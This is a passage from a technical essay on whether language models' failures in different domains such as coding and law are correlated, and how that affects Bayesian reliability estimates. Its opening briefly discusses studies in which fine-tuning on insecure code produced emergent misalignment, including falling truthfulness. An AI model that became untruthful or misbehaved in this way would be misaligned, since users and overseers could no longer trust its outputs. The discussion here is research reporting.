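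Whether the damage spreads also depends on when training stops. In the cases where training on insecure code led to misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before the misalignment appeared. A developer who stopped at that point would have a model that writes insecure code but behaves normally elsewhere. But in two cases, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the coding task, so stopping early enough to prevent the drop would also have left most of the task unlearned.

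Schreiber and Goldstein also cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment through legal fine-tuning. Insecure code and bad legal training can therefore cause misbehaviour in other domains. But neither result shows that training on insecure code makes a model worse at ordinary legal work, such as finding the right precedent.

### What separate training data would require

Separate training data justifies treating failure rates in coding and law as independent only if two conditions hold. Text that improves coding must have almost no effect on legal performance, and vice versa. The amount and quality of the code must also be unrelated to the amount and quality of the legal text, across all the models the assessor considers possible. Taking code and legal text from different websites doesn't guarantee either condition. Both conditions also apply to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

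Real corpora may partly satisfy the condition about effects. Answers to the factual questions that Ruis and colleagues studied mostly depended on different documents, and an answer about a Python library probably depends on different pages from an answer about a statute. Skills are less separate, since programs in the training data that calculate slopes influenced answers to mathematics questions, and training on code seems to have improved legal reasoning in at least one study.

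Training sources also overlap and rarely follow the boundaries between domains. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, notes that nearly every large model trains on text from several sources. Zhao, Fang and colleagues counted a document as code only if more than 60% of it was code after removing comments and standard boilerplate. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages and similar material in a separate mixed category. Zhao, Chang and colleagues assigned three of their sources, including a collection of academic papers, each to code, mathematics and general knowledge at once.

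Neither corpus has a separate source for law, so the web, books and encyclopedias presumably supply most of the legal text and much of what the models learn about everything else. A change to the web data could then affect both the models' legal knowledge and the explanations of code they learn from on ordinary websites.

Developers sometimes deliberately create overlap between the training data for different domains. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that turns mathematics material into code and code into mathematics material. If a mathematics problem has a wrong solution, this process could copy the mistake into the coding data.

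The condition about amount and quality is even harder to meet, because the same team usually prepares all the data. Zhao, Fang and colleagues scored text from every domain with a common framework of more than 300 measures, and the scores determined how often each document appeared in training. They also used some criteria specific to code or mathematics, but a flaw in the common framework would affect every domain. A developer's total budget for training text also affects every domain.

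For most commercial models, the developer keeps the training corpus secret, so an assessor can't know how much code and legal text it contains or how carefully each was filtered. Poor coding results are then some evidence that the corpus is small or badly filtered, and the assessor should expect a higher failure rate in law unless they have reason to think the developer favoured one domain at the expense of the other.

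## Do models trained on similar data fail on the same questions?

Developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites, so models from different companies could learn the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are the best-measured kind of correlated failure, because researchers only need several models' answers to the same questions. But comparing different models on the same questions doesn't show whether a single model's failures in different domains, such as coding and law, go together.

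### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On average, pairs of models did so 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and 60% of the time on HELM, where questions have four. If models picked wrong options at random, the rates would be 13% and 33%.

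Pairs of models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on HELM. Some pairs with no publicly stated connection gave almost identical wrong answers. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

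However, random choice is a weak baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and the researchers acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong options that are closer to correct. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, because good models will all choose the right option and be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds that models can favour certain answer positions, so two models could agree more than a third of the time without sharing any false belief.

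The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions. If two models each fail 20% of questions and their failures are independent, both would fail on 4%, and they could still give the same wrong answer on most of that 4%. Two models could also fail on exactly the same 20% and choose different wrong options each time. Agreement on the wrong answer matters to someone who takes a vote among models, but reliability depends on whether both fail.

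In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but the vote may have scored lower simply because it included weaker models. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions, which is stronger evidence that they share failures. Even if each model had failed half the questions independently, all 15 would have failed together on only about one question in 33,000. Errors in the answer key might account for part of the 1.6%.

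### Adjusting for accuracy

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with the score

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is how often the two models give the same answer, taking into account the probability each assigns to every option. The expected agreement, c_exp, is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. For two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they agree 88% of the time, the score is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36.

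Goel and colleagues applied the score to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend held in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which include law and computer science. It was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

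Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 newer models on ten benchmarks, using five answers from each model to every question. For each pair of models, they also accounted for tempting wrong options by checking how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer to that question. Pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

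They then compared the models' writing by giving each model 100 open-ended prompts and using a file-compression program to measure how many patterns two models' responses had in common. The pairs with the least in common had an average excess of 0.09 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.17 for the pairs with the most. Models that are similar on one kind of task therefore tend to be somewhat similar on another, though the association was weak after they controlled for accuracy and similarity in meaning.

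Neither score fully accounts for some questions being harder than others. Both calculate the expected number of joint failures from each model's average accuracy, which gives too low a number whenever difficulty varies. Goel and colleagues did check whether difficulty explains their trend, and found about the same similarity on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest.

### Why independent programs fail together

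Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same safety-critical program and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. If the programs failed independently, two of them would rarely fail on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why separate teams don't guarantee this. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. The teams don't communicate, so the chance that two programs both fail on that input is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

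$$P(\text{both fail})=E\big[\theta(x)^2\big]=\big(E[\theta(x)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(x)\big)$$

The probability that two programs both fail on an input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs. Suppose the failure rate is 2% on half of the inputs and 18% on the other half. The average is 10%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs. The variance adds 0.64 percentage points, which raises the joint failure rate to 1.64%. When one program fails on an input, the other therefore has a 16.4% chance of failing on it too, instead of 10%.

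These two programs would get 0.07 on Goel and colleagues' measure if their answers were scored only as right or wrong. A positive score therefore doesn't by itself show that two models copied a mistake from the same text. Shared text can still make a question hard. If few websites explain a rule of Colombian law correctly, θ(x) will be high for every model that learned from the web.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. On 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed, about ten times the roughly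 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities, so a common teacher wasn't the explanation. Some students had misunderstood the geometry. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the mistakes only one person makes and leave the common ones. They caution that their result comes from a single small program and might not apply to others.

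In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed an initial test, and 27 of those never failed. More than one program failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs used the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different programming languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

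Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures.

### Is the training data to blame?

Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but most of these studies can't separate it from other causes. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same pictures. Two methods based on decision trees made very similar errors, as did two convolutional networks (a design widely used for images), but the convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other methods. In this case, the same training data led to strongly correlated errors only when the methods were also similar. Errors were correlated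 more widely among the language models they fine-tuned on one set of financial news, which they attribute to the models' similar design.

Goel and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether models with the same design are more similar. They compared two versions of the model Falcon3, one a transformer, like most language models, and the other based on an alternative design called Mamba. Before instruction training, the transformer version was more similar to the Mamba version (0.06) than to transformers from other developers (0.02 to 0.04). After instruction training, it was more similar to the other transformers (0.16 to 0.17) than to the Mamba version (0.11). The comparison covers very few models, and the developers may also have used different instruction data.

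Models from one family don't always make more similar errors than unrelated models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, and the correlations were not distinguishably higher for pairs from the same family. When one model answered the same questions twice, its two sets of errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91. Similar training text and features of the questions are possible causes of the shared errors. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

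The same uncertainty affects a study of forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. Spiro lists overlapping training data as a possible explanation, along with similar training on human feedback and the models' shared transformer design, but doesn't try to separate their effects.

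These correlations are also weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they appear. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Errors could correlate at 0.80 even between two forecasters who chose their probabilities independently of each other and of the events, if half the events happened and each set of forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The three models were more accurate than such forecasters, so this calculation doesn't fully describe them, but a correlation near 0.8 is not enough to establish a common bias. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

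*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has a similar weakness in its third data set, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Each error is the model's rating minus a human rating, so any oddity in the human rating affects the errors of all 20 models at once.

### From two models to two domains

Models can fail on the same questions even when failures in one domain don't predict failures in another. If every model in a group failed 10% of coding tasks and 10% of law tasks, with the same mix of easy and hard tasks as in the software example, any two would fail together on 1.64% of questions. But an assessor who already knew the group's failure rates would learn nothing about one model's failure rate in law from its coding failures, because all the models have the same rate.

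Among the earlier models A, B and C, by contrast, those that fail more often in coding also fail more often in law. But A and C can still fail independently on each question if all the questions in a domain are equally hard.

Variation in difficulty doesn't link one model's outcomes either, as long as its tasks arrive separately. If someone draws a coding task and a law task at random, the model in the example fails both 1% of the time. The extra 0.64 points appear only when two models get the same input. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that a single model tends to get right or wrong together. It detected no such groups when the model sampled each answer independently. They appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This supports treating one model's outcomes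 as independent once the failure rates are known and each task has a fresh session, though shared instructions could still link coding and law outcomes.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula does apply across domains when hard tasks in each domain arrive together. A company negotiating a complicated software licence might send a model difficult code and difficult contracts in the same week, and routine work in other weeks. If the coding task and the law task are always both hard or both easy, the model fails both 1.64% of the time, even though nothing inside the model connects the two skills. The dependence comes from the operational profile, the mix of tasks the model receives in use, so an assessor would have to look for it in usage records.

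Littlewood and Miller later extended the formula to programs written by different methods, which can differ in the inputs they are likely to fail on. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in the earlier equation for coding and law. If the inputs on which one method's programs fail 18% of the time are the ones on which the other's fail 2% of the time, the joint failure rate is 0.36%, lower than it would be if the failures were independent. But Littlewood and Miller average over inputs, while an assessor of coding and law averages over the failure rates that one model might have. A large covariance over inputs is therefore no evidence about the size of the covariance the assessor needs.

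Shared errors are still useful for predicting failures within a domain. If every model tested so far has failed a particular legal question, a new model will probably fail it too. That prediction uses other models' legal results. A link between domains would let an assessor predict legal failures from the new model's own coding results. HIP-LLM doesn't use other models' results or links between domains to predict failures.

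Li and colleagues also define a correlation that is much closer to the correlation between failures in different domains. Researchers would fine-tune several foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) for two different tasks, calculate each foundation model's average error on each task, and correlate the two averages across the foundation models. If the tasks were coding and law, a high correlation would mean that foundation models that do poorly at coding after fine-tuning usually do poorly at law too, even if no two models ever failed on the same question.

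## How would correlation between domains change a reliability estimate?

HIP-LLM sets the correlation between coding and law to zero, and the HiBayES priors imply about 0.99. On leaderboards, benchmarks in different categories typically correlate at about 0.7. Raising the assumed correlation from 0 to 0.7 can nearly triple the uncertainty about a model's overall success rate or make almost no difference, depending mainly on how many tasks the assessor has run in each domain.

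### A prior with an adjustable link

To use a value between the two extremes, an assessor needs a prior whose link they can set. The simplest one works in log-odds, which can take any value and therefore suit normal distributions. For the success rate θ in domain i,

$$\log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i}=\mu+\lambda_iF+\delta_i,\qquad F\sim\mathrm{Normal}(0,1),\quad \delta_i\sim\mathrm{Normal}(0,\tau_i)$$

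Here μ is the common level, which is what the assessor expects of a typical model. F is a factor that all domains share, and λ is the domain's loading on it. The last part, δ, is specific to the domain and unrelated to the others. If the assessor knows μ, the correlation between two domains is

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\sqrt{(\lambda_i^2+\tau_i^2)(\lambda_j^2+\tau_j^2)}}$$

An assessor who wants a standard deviation of 0.8 in each domain and a correlation of 0.7 would set the loadings to 0.67 and the standard deviation of the specific parts to 0.44. If the assessor is also unsure of μ, that uncertainty affects every domain equally and raises the correlation above 0.7.

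Luettgau and colleagues use a prior of this form in HiBayES, but with the same loading for every domain. Separate loadings let some domains be more closely linked than others, and a negative loading can represent a trade-off between domains.

A single shared factor can't represent every pattern of correlation. If mathematics and coding correlate at 0.7, and coding and law also correlate at 0.7, a single-factor model implies a correlation of at least 0.49 between mathematics and law. An assessor who thinks mathematics and law are barely related needs a model with two factors, in which coding loads on both.

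Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest grouping linked domains as subdomains of one synthetic domain, which can come close to this prior in the simplest case. Suppose each domain has one benchmark, and the assessor wants a mean success rate of 90%, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a correlation of 0.7. HIP-LLM gives these values with a = 71.4, b = 7.9 and a concentration near 184. But in their baseline settings, a and b are at most 12 and the average concentration is at most 25, so an assessor who copied them would get a much vaguer prior.

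Grouping loses some accuracy when each domain has several benchmarks, because it treats every pair as equally correlated. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 between basic Python and data-science Python, 0.9 between contracts and case law, and 0.5 between either Python benchmark and either legal one. If the assessor groups all four, a reasonable compromise is to use the average over the six pairs, 0.63. Suppose also that the prior estimate for each benchmark is 88%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, and that thorough testing puts one benchmark other than data-science Python at 69%. With the true correlations, the data-science estimate should fall to 72% if the weak benchmark is basic Python and to 80% if it is contracts. With grouping, it falls to 78% in both cases. Both errors are smaller than the 8-point error from ignoring the contracts result, which would leave the estimate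 at 88%.

### The spread of the overall success rate

The overall success rate is a weighted average of the domain rates. Its variance includes a term for every pair of domains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta)=\sum_iW_i^2\sigma_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}W_iW_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

If every domain has the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta)=\sigma^2\Big[\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_iW_i^2\Big]$$

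With m equally weighted domains, the sum of the squared weights is 1/m. Suppose ten such domains each have an expected success rate of 90% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If their success rates are independent, the overall rate has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, because higher-than-expected rates in some domains offset lower-than-expected rates in others. If every pair of domains has a correlation of 0.7, the rates offset each other much less and the standard deviation is 3.4 points.

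Ten domains with this correlation give an average as uncertain as that of

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{7.3}\approx1.4$$

independent domains. Adding more domains barely helps, since this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4.

Using independent priors for the domains therefore means assuming a lot about the overall rate, which the assessor may not have intended. A beta prior with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 4 points carries as much information as about 56 tests. Ten such priors, if independent, carry as much information about the overall rate as about 560 tests, though the assessor may not have run any. With a correlation of 0.7 between domains, the equivalent is only about 77 tests.

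Correlation matters less when most use falls in one domain. In the HIP-LLM experiments, reasoning had 85% of the weight and coding 15%. If both domains had the same prior standard deviation, a correlation of 0.7 between them would make the standard deviation of the overall rate 11% larger than if they were independent. With equal weights, the increase would be 30%.

### Twenty tasks without a failure

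Wider uncertainty doesn't always mean a lower estimate. For a success rate with mean $\bar\theta$, the expected chance of completing n tasks without a failure is approximately

$$E[\theta^n]\approx\bar\theta^{\,n}\left[1+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\bar\theta^{\,2}}\right]$$

This keeps terms up to the variance and ignores the finer shape of the distribution. In the ten-domain example, the expected chance of twenty successes in a row is 12.6% with independent domains and 15.5% with a correlation of 0.7. (If the overall rate follows a beta distribution, the exact figure for the correlated case is 15.4%.)

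Correlation makes both high and low success rates more likely. This raises the chance of completing twenty tasks without a failure, because high rates contribute most to the average, as in the earlier example with ten tasks. A success rate of 95% gives a 36% chance of twenty clean tasks, and a rate of 85% gives 4%. The average of those two chances is 20%, compared with 12% for a success rate of 90%.

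A regulator who wants a figure that the model will probably exceed should lower it when domains are correlated, even though the expected chance of completing twenty tasks without a failure goes up. With the same prior and a normal approximation, the overall success rate has a 5% chance of being below 87.9% if the domains are independent, and below 84.4% if they correlate at 0.7. At those rates, the chance of completing all twenty tasks is about 8% and 3%, respectively.

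Correlation can also make it more credible that a model meets a standard in every domain. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the model meets the standard in each of ten domains. If their beliefs about the domains are independent, the model has a 35% chance of meeting the standard in all ten. If the log-odds are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7 between domains, the chance is about 69%, because the cases where the model falls short in different domains overlap more.

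Correlation does not change the expected chance if each user picks one domain and stays in it for all twenty tasks. The expected chance is then the average of the chances in each domain, as in the hidden Markov extension of HIP-LLM, and each of those depends only on beliefs about that domain. In the ten-domain example, the average is about 17%.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

An assessor who can't justify a particular value for the correlation could calculate the best and worst cases over all possible forms of dependence. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) describes the same problem in finance, where a risk manager knows the distribution of each loss but not how the losses depend on each other. Modelling that dependence is extremely difficult when there are many losses.

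*Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) reviews the mathematics of extreme positive and negative dependence. At the positive extreme, all the rates rise and fall together because each is an increasing function of the same hidden variable. This maximises the expected value of any convex function of their sum. A convex function is one whose graph curves upwards, such as the twentieth power for positive numbers. With two domains, the expected value is lowest under perfect negative dependence, where one rate is high exactly when the other is low. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) states both limits for the sum of two variables. With three or more domains, no single arrangement is the negative extreme for every purpose, because three rates can't all move in opposite directions.

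For ten equally weighted domains, the overall success rate varies least when every pair of domains has a correlation of −1/9. If the rates are also roughly normal, their deviations from their expected values cancel exactly, so the overall rate is always 90% and the expected chance of completing twenty tasks without a failure is 12.2%. At the positive extreme, all ten rates are identical and the chance is about 16.7%. Independent domains give 12.6%, which is close to the bottom of this range.

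A range of 12.2% to 16.7% is narrow enough to be useful, but some other questions have much wider bounds. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, for each of ten domains, that the model meets the standard. The probability that it meets the standard in all ten could be as high as 90%, if falling short in one domain always means falling short in all of them. It could also be zero, if the model always falls short in exactly one domain and each domain is equally likely to be the one.

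The cautious lower figure for the overall rate, its 5th percentile, can be lower than it is under perfect positive dependence. Blanchet, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation*, derive limits on such percentiles for sums of variables with any dependence between them. Under perfect positive dependence, there is a 5% chance that the overall rate is below 83.4%. Other arrangements could lower this threshold to nearly 81.8%. All ten domains would still be at their worst in the same 5% of cases, but a different few would be exceptionally bad each time, so the average would be consistently low. An assessor who treats a correlation of 1 as the worst case would miss this possibility, though it is contrived.

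These bounds take the distribution for each domain as given, which is reasonable only if the assessor has tested each domain directly. The estimate for an untested domain depends on how its failures relate to those in the tested domains, and without any assumption about that relationship, the range of possible estimates can be very wide.

### A domain nobody has tested

Suppose an assessor has tested a model thoroughly in coding but not at all in law. Before any tests, they put the log-odds of success in each domain at 2.0, a success rate of 88%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Coding turns out to be at 0.8, a success rate of 69%. With a correlation of ρ, the central estimate for law becomes

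$$2.0+\rho\,(0.8-2.0)$$

If the domains are independent, the estimated success rate in law stays at 88%. A correlation of 0.7 lowers the estimated log-odds of success to 1.16, which is a success rate of 76%. The correlation implied by the HiBayES priors would lower the rate to about 69%. If the assessor made no assumption about the correlation, the estimate could be anywhere from 69% to 96%.

The relative difference is much larger over many tasks. The chance of completing twenty law tasks without a failure is 8% at a success rate of 88%, but only 0.4% at a rate of 76%.

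The coding estimate won't be exact if the assessor has run only a few tasks. If the model succeeds on 14 of 20 coding tasks, the estimate for law falls only to about 80%, because chance might explain part of the poor coding result.

Even if the assessor knows the model's exact success rate on coding, they remain very unsure about its success rate on law. The standard deviation of the law log-odds falls only from 0.80 to 0.57, and the 90% interval for the law success rate runs from 56% to 89%. Testing the model on about eight law tasks would reduce the uncertainty by the same amount.

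Testing more domains helps, but there is a limit. With k thoroughly tested domains, all equally correlated with law and with each other, the assessor should move the law estimate by the fraction

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

of the average surprise. Nine tested domains with average log-odds of 0.8 would lower the law estimate to 70% and leave a standard deviation of 0.46. No number of other domains could bring it below 0.44, which is the standard deviation of the part specific to law. Knowing nine other domains exactly is worth about fifteen law tasks. An assessor who can run even a few dozen law tasks should do so, and use the link mainly for domains where testing is impractical.

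### When the link hardly matters

As the assessor tests each domain, beliefs about its success rate depend more on its own results and less on the link. Suppose that two domains have the same prior standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, and that the assessor runs n tasks in each. If the success rate is near p, the correlation that remains in the assessor's beliefs is approximately

$$\rho_{\text{after}}=\frac{\rho}{1+(1-\rho^2)\,\dfrac{n\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}}$$

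The fraction in the denominator compares the variance of the prior with the sampling variance of the test result. The table applies the formula to success rates of about 90%, a prior standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a prior correlation of 0.7. Its last two columns show the standard deviation of the two domains' average success rate, in percentage points.

| Tests in each domain | Remaining correlation | Spread with linked prior | Spread with independent prior |
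|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.69 | 2.83 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 2.91 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

After 1,000 tests of a model in coding and 1,000 in law, an assessor who wrongly assumed the two domains were independent would report almost the same uncertainty as one who used the right correlation. Scores in the two domains would still correlate at 0.7 across a leaderboard, but the law tests would measure this model's reliability in law so precisely that its coding results would add little to the estimate.

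The larger of the two simulations by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues supports this. They generated between 1,000 and 10,000 artificial results for each of four subdomains. With the correct operational profile, the central estimate was 59.29% with HiBayES, which links success rates, and 59.28% with a method that doesn't pool at all. Their 90% intervals were also nearly the same. (The published figures for HIP-LLM itself must contain an error, because its central estimates, 57.8% to 58.0%, lie outside its own 90% interval of 58.3% to 60.2%.)

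The count of tests should include each task only once. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in the GAIA benchmark. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Ten attempts at such a task give little more information than one about the failure rate for the whole domain. An assessor with 1,000 results from 100 tasks should therefore use a number close to 100 in the formula, which leaves a correlation of about 0.37 rather than 0.07.

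### Sparse data

Assessors often can't afford to run 1,000 tasks in each domain. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task on some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. At $200 per task, 1,000 tasks in each of two domains would cost $400,000.

When data are scarce, correlation between domains can change the central estimate as well as the spread. In the earlier example of ten equally weighted domains, each has a prior mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 4 points. If the model succeeds on 16 of 20 tasks in each domain, its raw success rate is 80%. With independent priors, the assessor treats each low result as separate bad luck and estimates the overall rate at about 87%. With a correlation of 0.7, the same shortfall in all ten domains is strong evidence of a weaker model, and the estimate is about 83%. The chance of succeeding on 20 tasks in a row is about 7% at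 the first rate and 2% at the second.

Linking domains too tightly can also make estimates less accurate. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* compares three approaches in simulations with 100 models, 18 domains and between 50 and 100 questions per domain. The first estimates each domain separately, the second assumes a model has the same ability in every domain, and the third pulls the domain estimates towards a general ability by an adjustable amount. The adjustable method was clearly more accurate than separate estimation, however much the domains differed. Assuming the same ability in every domain was about as accurate as the adjustable method when the domains were very similar, but clearly less accurate when they differed more.

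The method of generating the simulated domains kept every correlation at 0.75 or above, so the simulations don't show how much linking would help at 0.5. The paper's theory gives a rough guide. If there are many models, the error of a separate estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of questions in that domain. With complete pooling, the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of questions, but pooling adds a bias that depends on how much the domains differ and that more questions can't remove. Complete pooling is therefore worthwhile only when the differences between domains are smaller than the noise in each domain's separate estimate.

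The adjustable method also sets the strength of the link from data, by trying several strengths and keeping the one that best predicts answers held out from the fitting. When the researchers applied it to 4,272 models on the MMLU exam, the best strength was intermediate. Forcing all 56 subjects to share one ability would have lowered 271 models by more than 1,000 places. A developer of a reliability method could use the same test to set the link between coding and law, given a leaderboard that covers both. Results from a single model aren't enough to set it, because they contain only one pair of rates.

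### After a model update

When a developer releases a new version of a model, the old test results are still relevant but no longer describe the current model exactly. Assessors of other software face the same problem, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) argue in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* that safe operation before an improvement should still count as evidence afterwards.

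An assessor could use their final beliefs about the old version of a system as the prior for the new one. *On reliability assessment when a software based system is replaced* (2019) proves that this can make the new version look more reliable than it is, even when the assessor is certain that it is better than the old one.

In an invented example, an assessor thinks that the old version of a model fails either 1% or 40% of law tasks, with equal probability. The new version fails 1% if the old one did, and 10% if the old one failed 40%. It then completes twenty law tasks without a failure. An assessor who reused the beliefs about the old version would practically rule out the 40% rate and expect a failure rate of 1.0%. But the improvement made the worse case harder to detect, because a model that fails 10% of tasks still has a 12% chance of completing twenty in a row. The correct prior therefore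 gives an expected failure rate of 2.2%.

Reusing old beliefs has another drawback when the assessor has tested several domains. After 1,000 tests in each, the assessor's beliefs about the old version's rates are almost uncorrelated. If they apply those beliefs unchanged to the new version, they treat its coding and law rates as nearly independent, although one change to the training could have affected both.

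A better prior starts from each domain's old rate and allows the changes since then to be correlated. Suppose coding and law were both known to be at log-odds of 2.0 (88%), and the assessor expects a model update to change each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The assessor retests only coding and finds that it has fallen to 1.5 (82%). If the changes have a correlation of 0.7, the estimate for law falls from 88% to 84%. If they are uncorrelated, it stays at 88%. If the correlation is −0.5, perhaps because the developer shifted training data from code to law, it rises to 90%.

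Real updates have improved some domains while making others worse, so a leaderboard correlation is not a good source for this value. An assessor who has no test results from the same developer's earlier updates should try both positive and negative values. If the result affects a decision, they should retest the model on law.

### Which correlation to use

An assessor who knows almost nothing about a model should use the raw correlation from a leaderboard. One who knows its size, its release date or its general performance on other tests should use the residual correlation, which is the correlation among models similar in those respects.

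In the linked prior, the standard deviation is 0.8 and the correlation between domains is 0.7. Each domain therefore has a variance of 0.64, of which 0.45 is shared and 0.19 is specific to the domain. If size and release date account for half of the shared variance, the shared part falls to 0.22 once the assessor knows them, and the specific part stays the same. Because only the shared part shrinks, the correlation falls to 0.54, and the standard deviation falls to 0.64.

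The correlation and the standard deviation have to change together, because an assessor who lowered only the correlation would still be too uncertain about the model's general level. The starting estimate should also move to the typical level for models of that size and age. If it stays at 88% and coding again turns out to be at 69%, the law estimate falls to 79% instead of 76%.

Studies of real scores don't agree on how far the correlation falls. It averaged 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size, and was 0.71 after Krakauer removed the trend over time. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, and neither included law. An assessor who knows a model's size and age could reasonably start with a correlation of about 0.5, then recalculate the estimate at 0.3 and 0.7. A lower starting value would be sensible if the developer is known to have worked mainly on code.

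The correlation also depends on the type of leaderboard. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* reports a median correlation of 0.92 between raw scores on pairs of MMLU subjects. But the models in its sample range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, about 98% of the entries are community variants of existing models, and all the questions have the same format. Applying 0.92 to a new commercial model's programming and contract work would almost certainly overstate the correlation between them.

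Noise in benchmark scores makes the observed correlation between domains weaker than the true one. An assessor can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the share of its score variance that comes from real differences between models. For example, if true success rates vary across models with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points around 90%, and each benchmark has 250 questions, then about 82% of the variance in scores is real. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.86.

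The next table shows how much the choice of correlation affects the earlier examples with ten domains and with an untested one.

| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent domains | Standard deviation of overall rate (points) | Expected chance of 20 clean tasks | Estimate for untested law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.3 | 12.6% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 13.8% | 84% |
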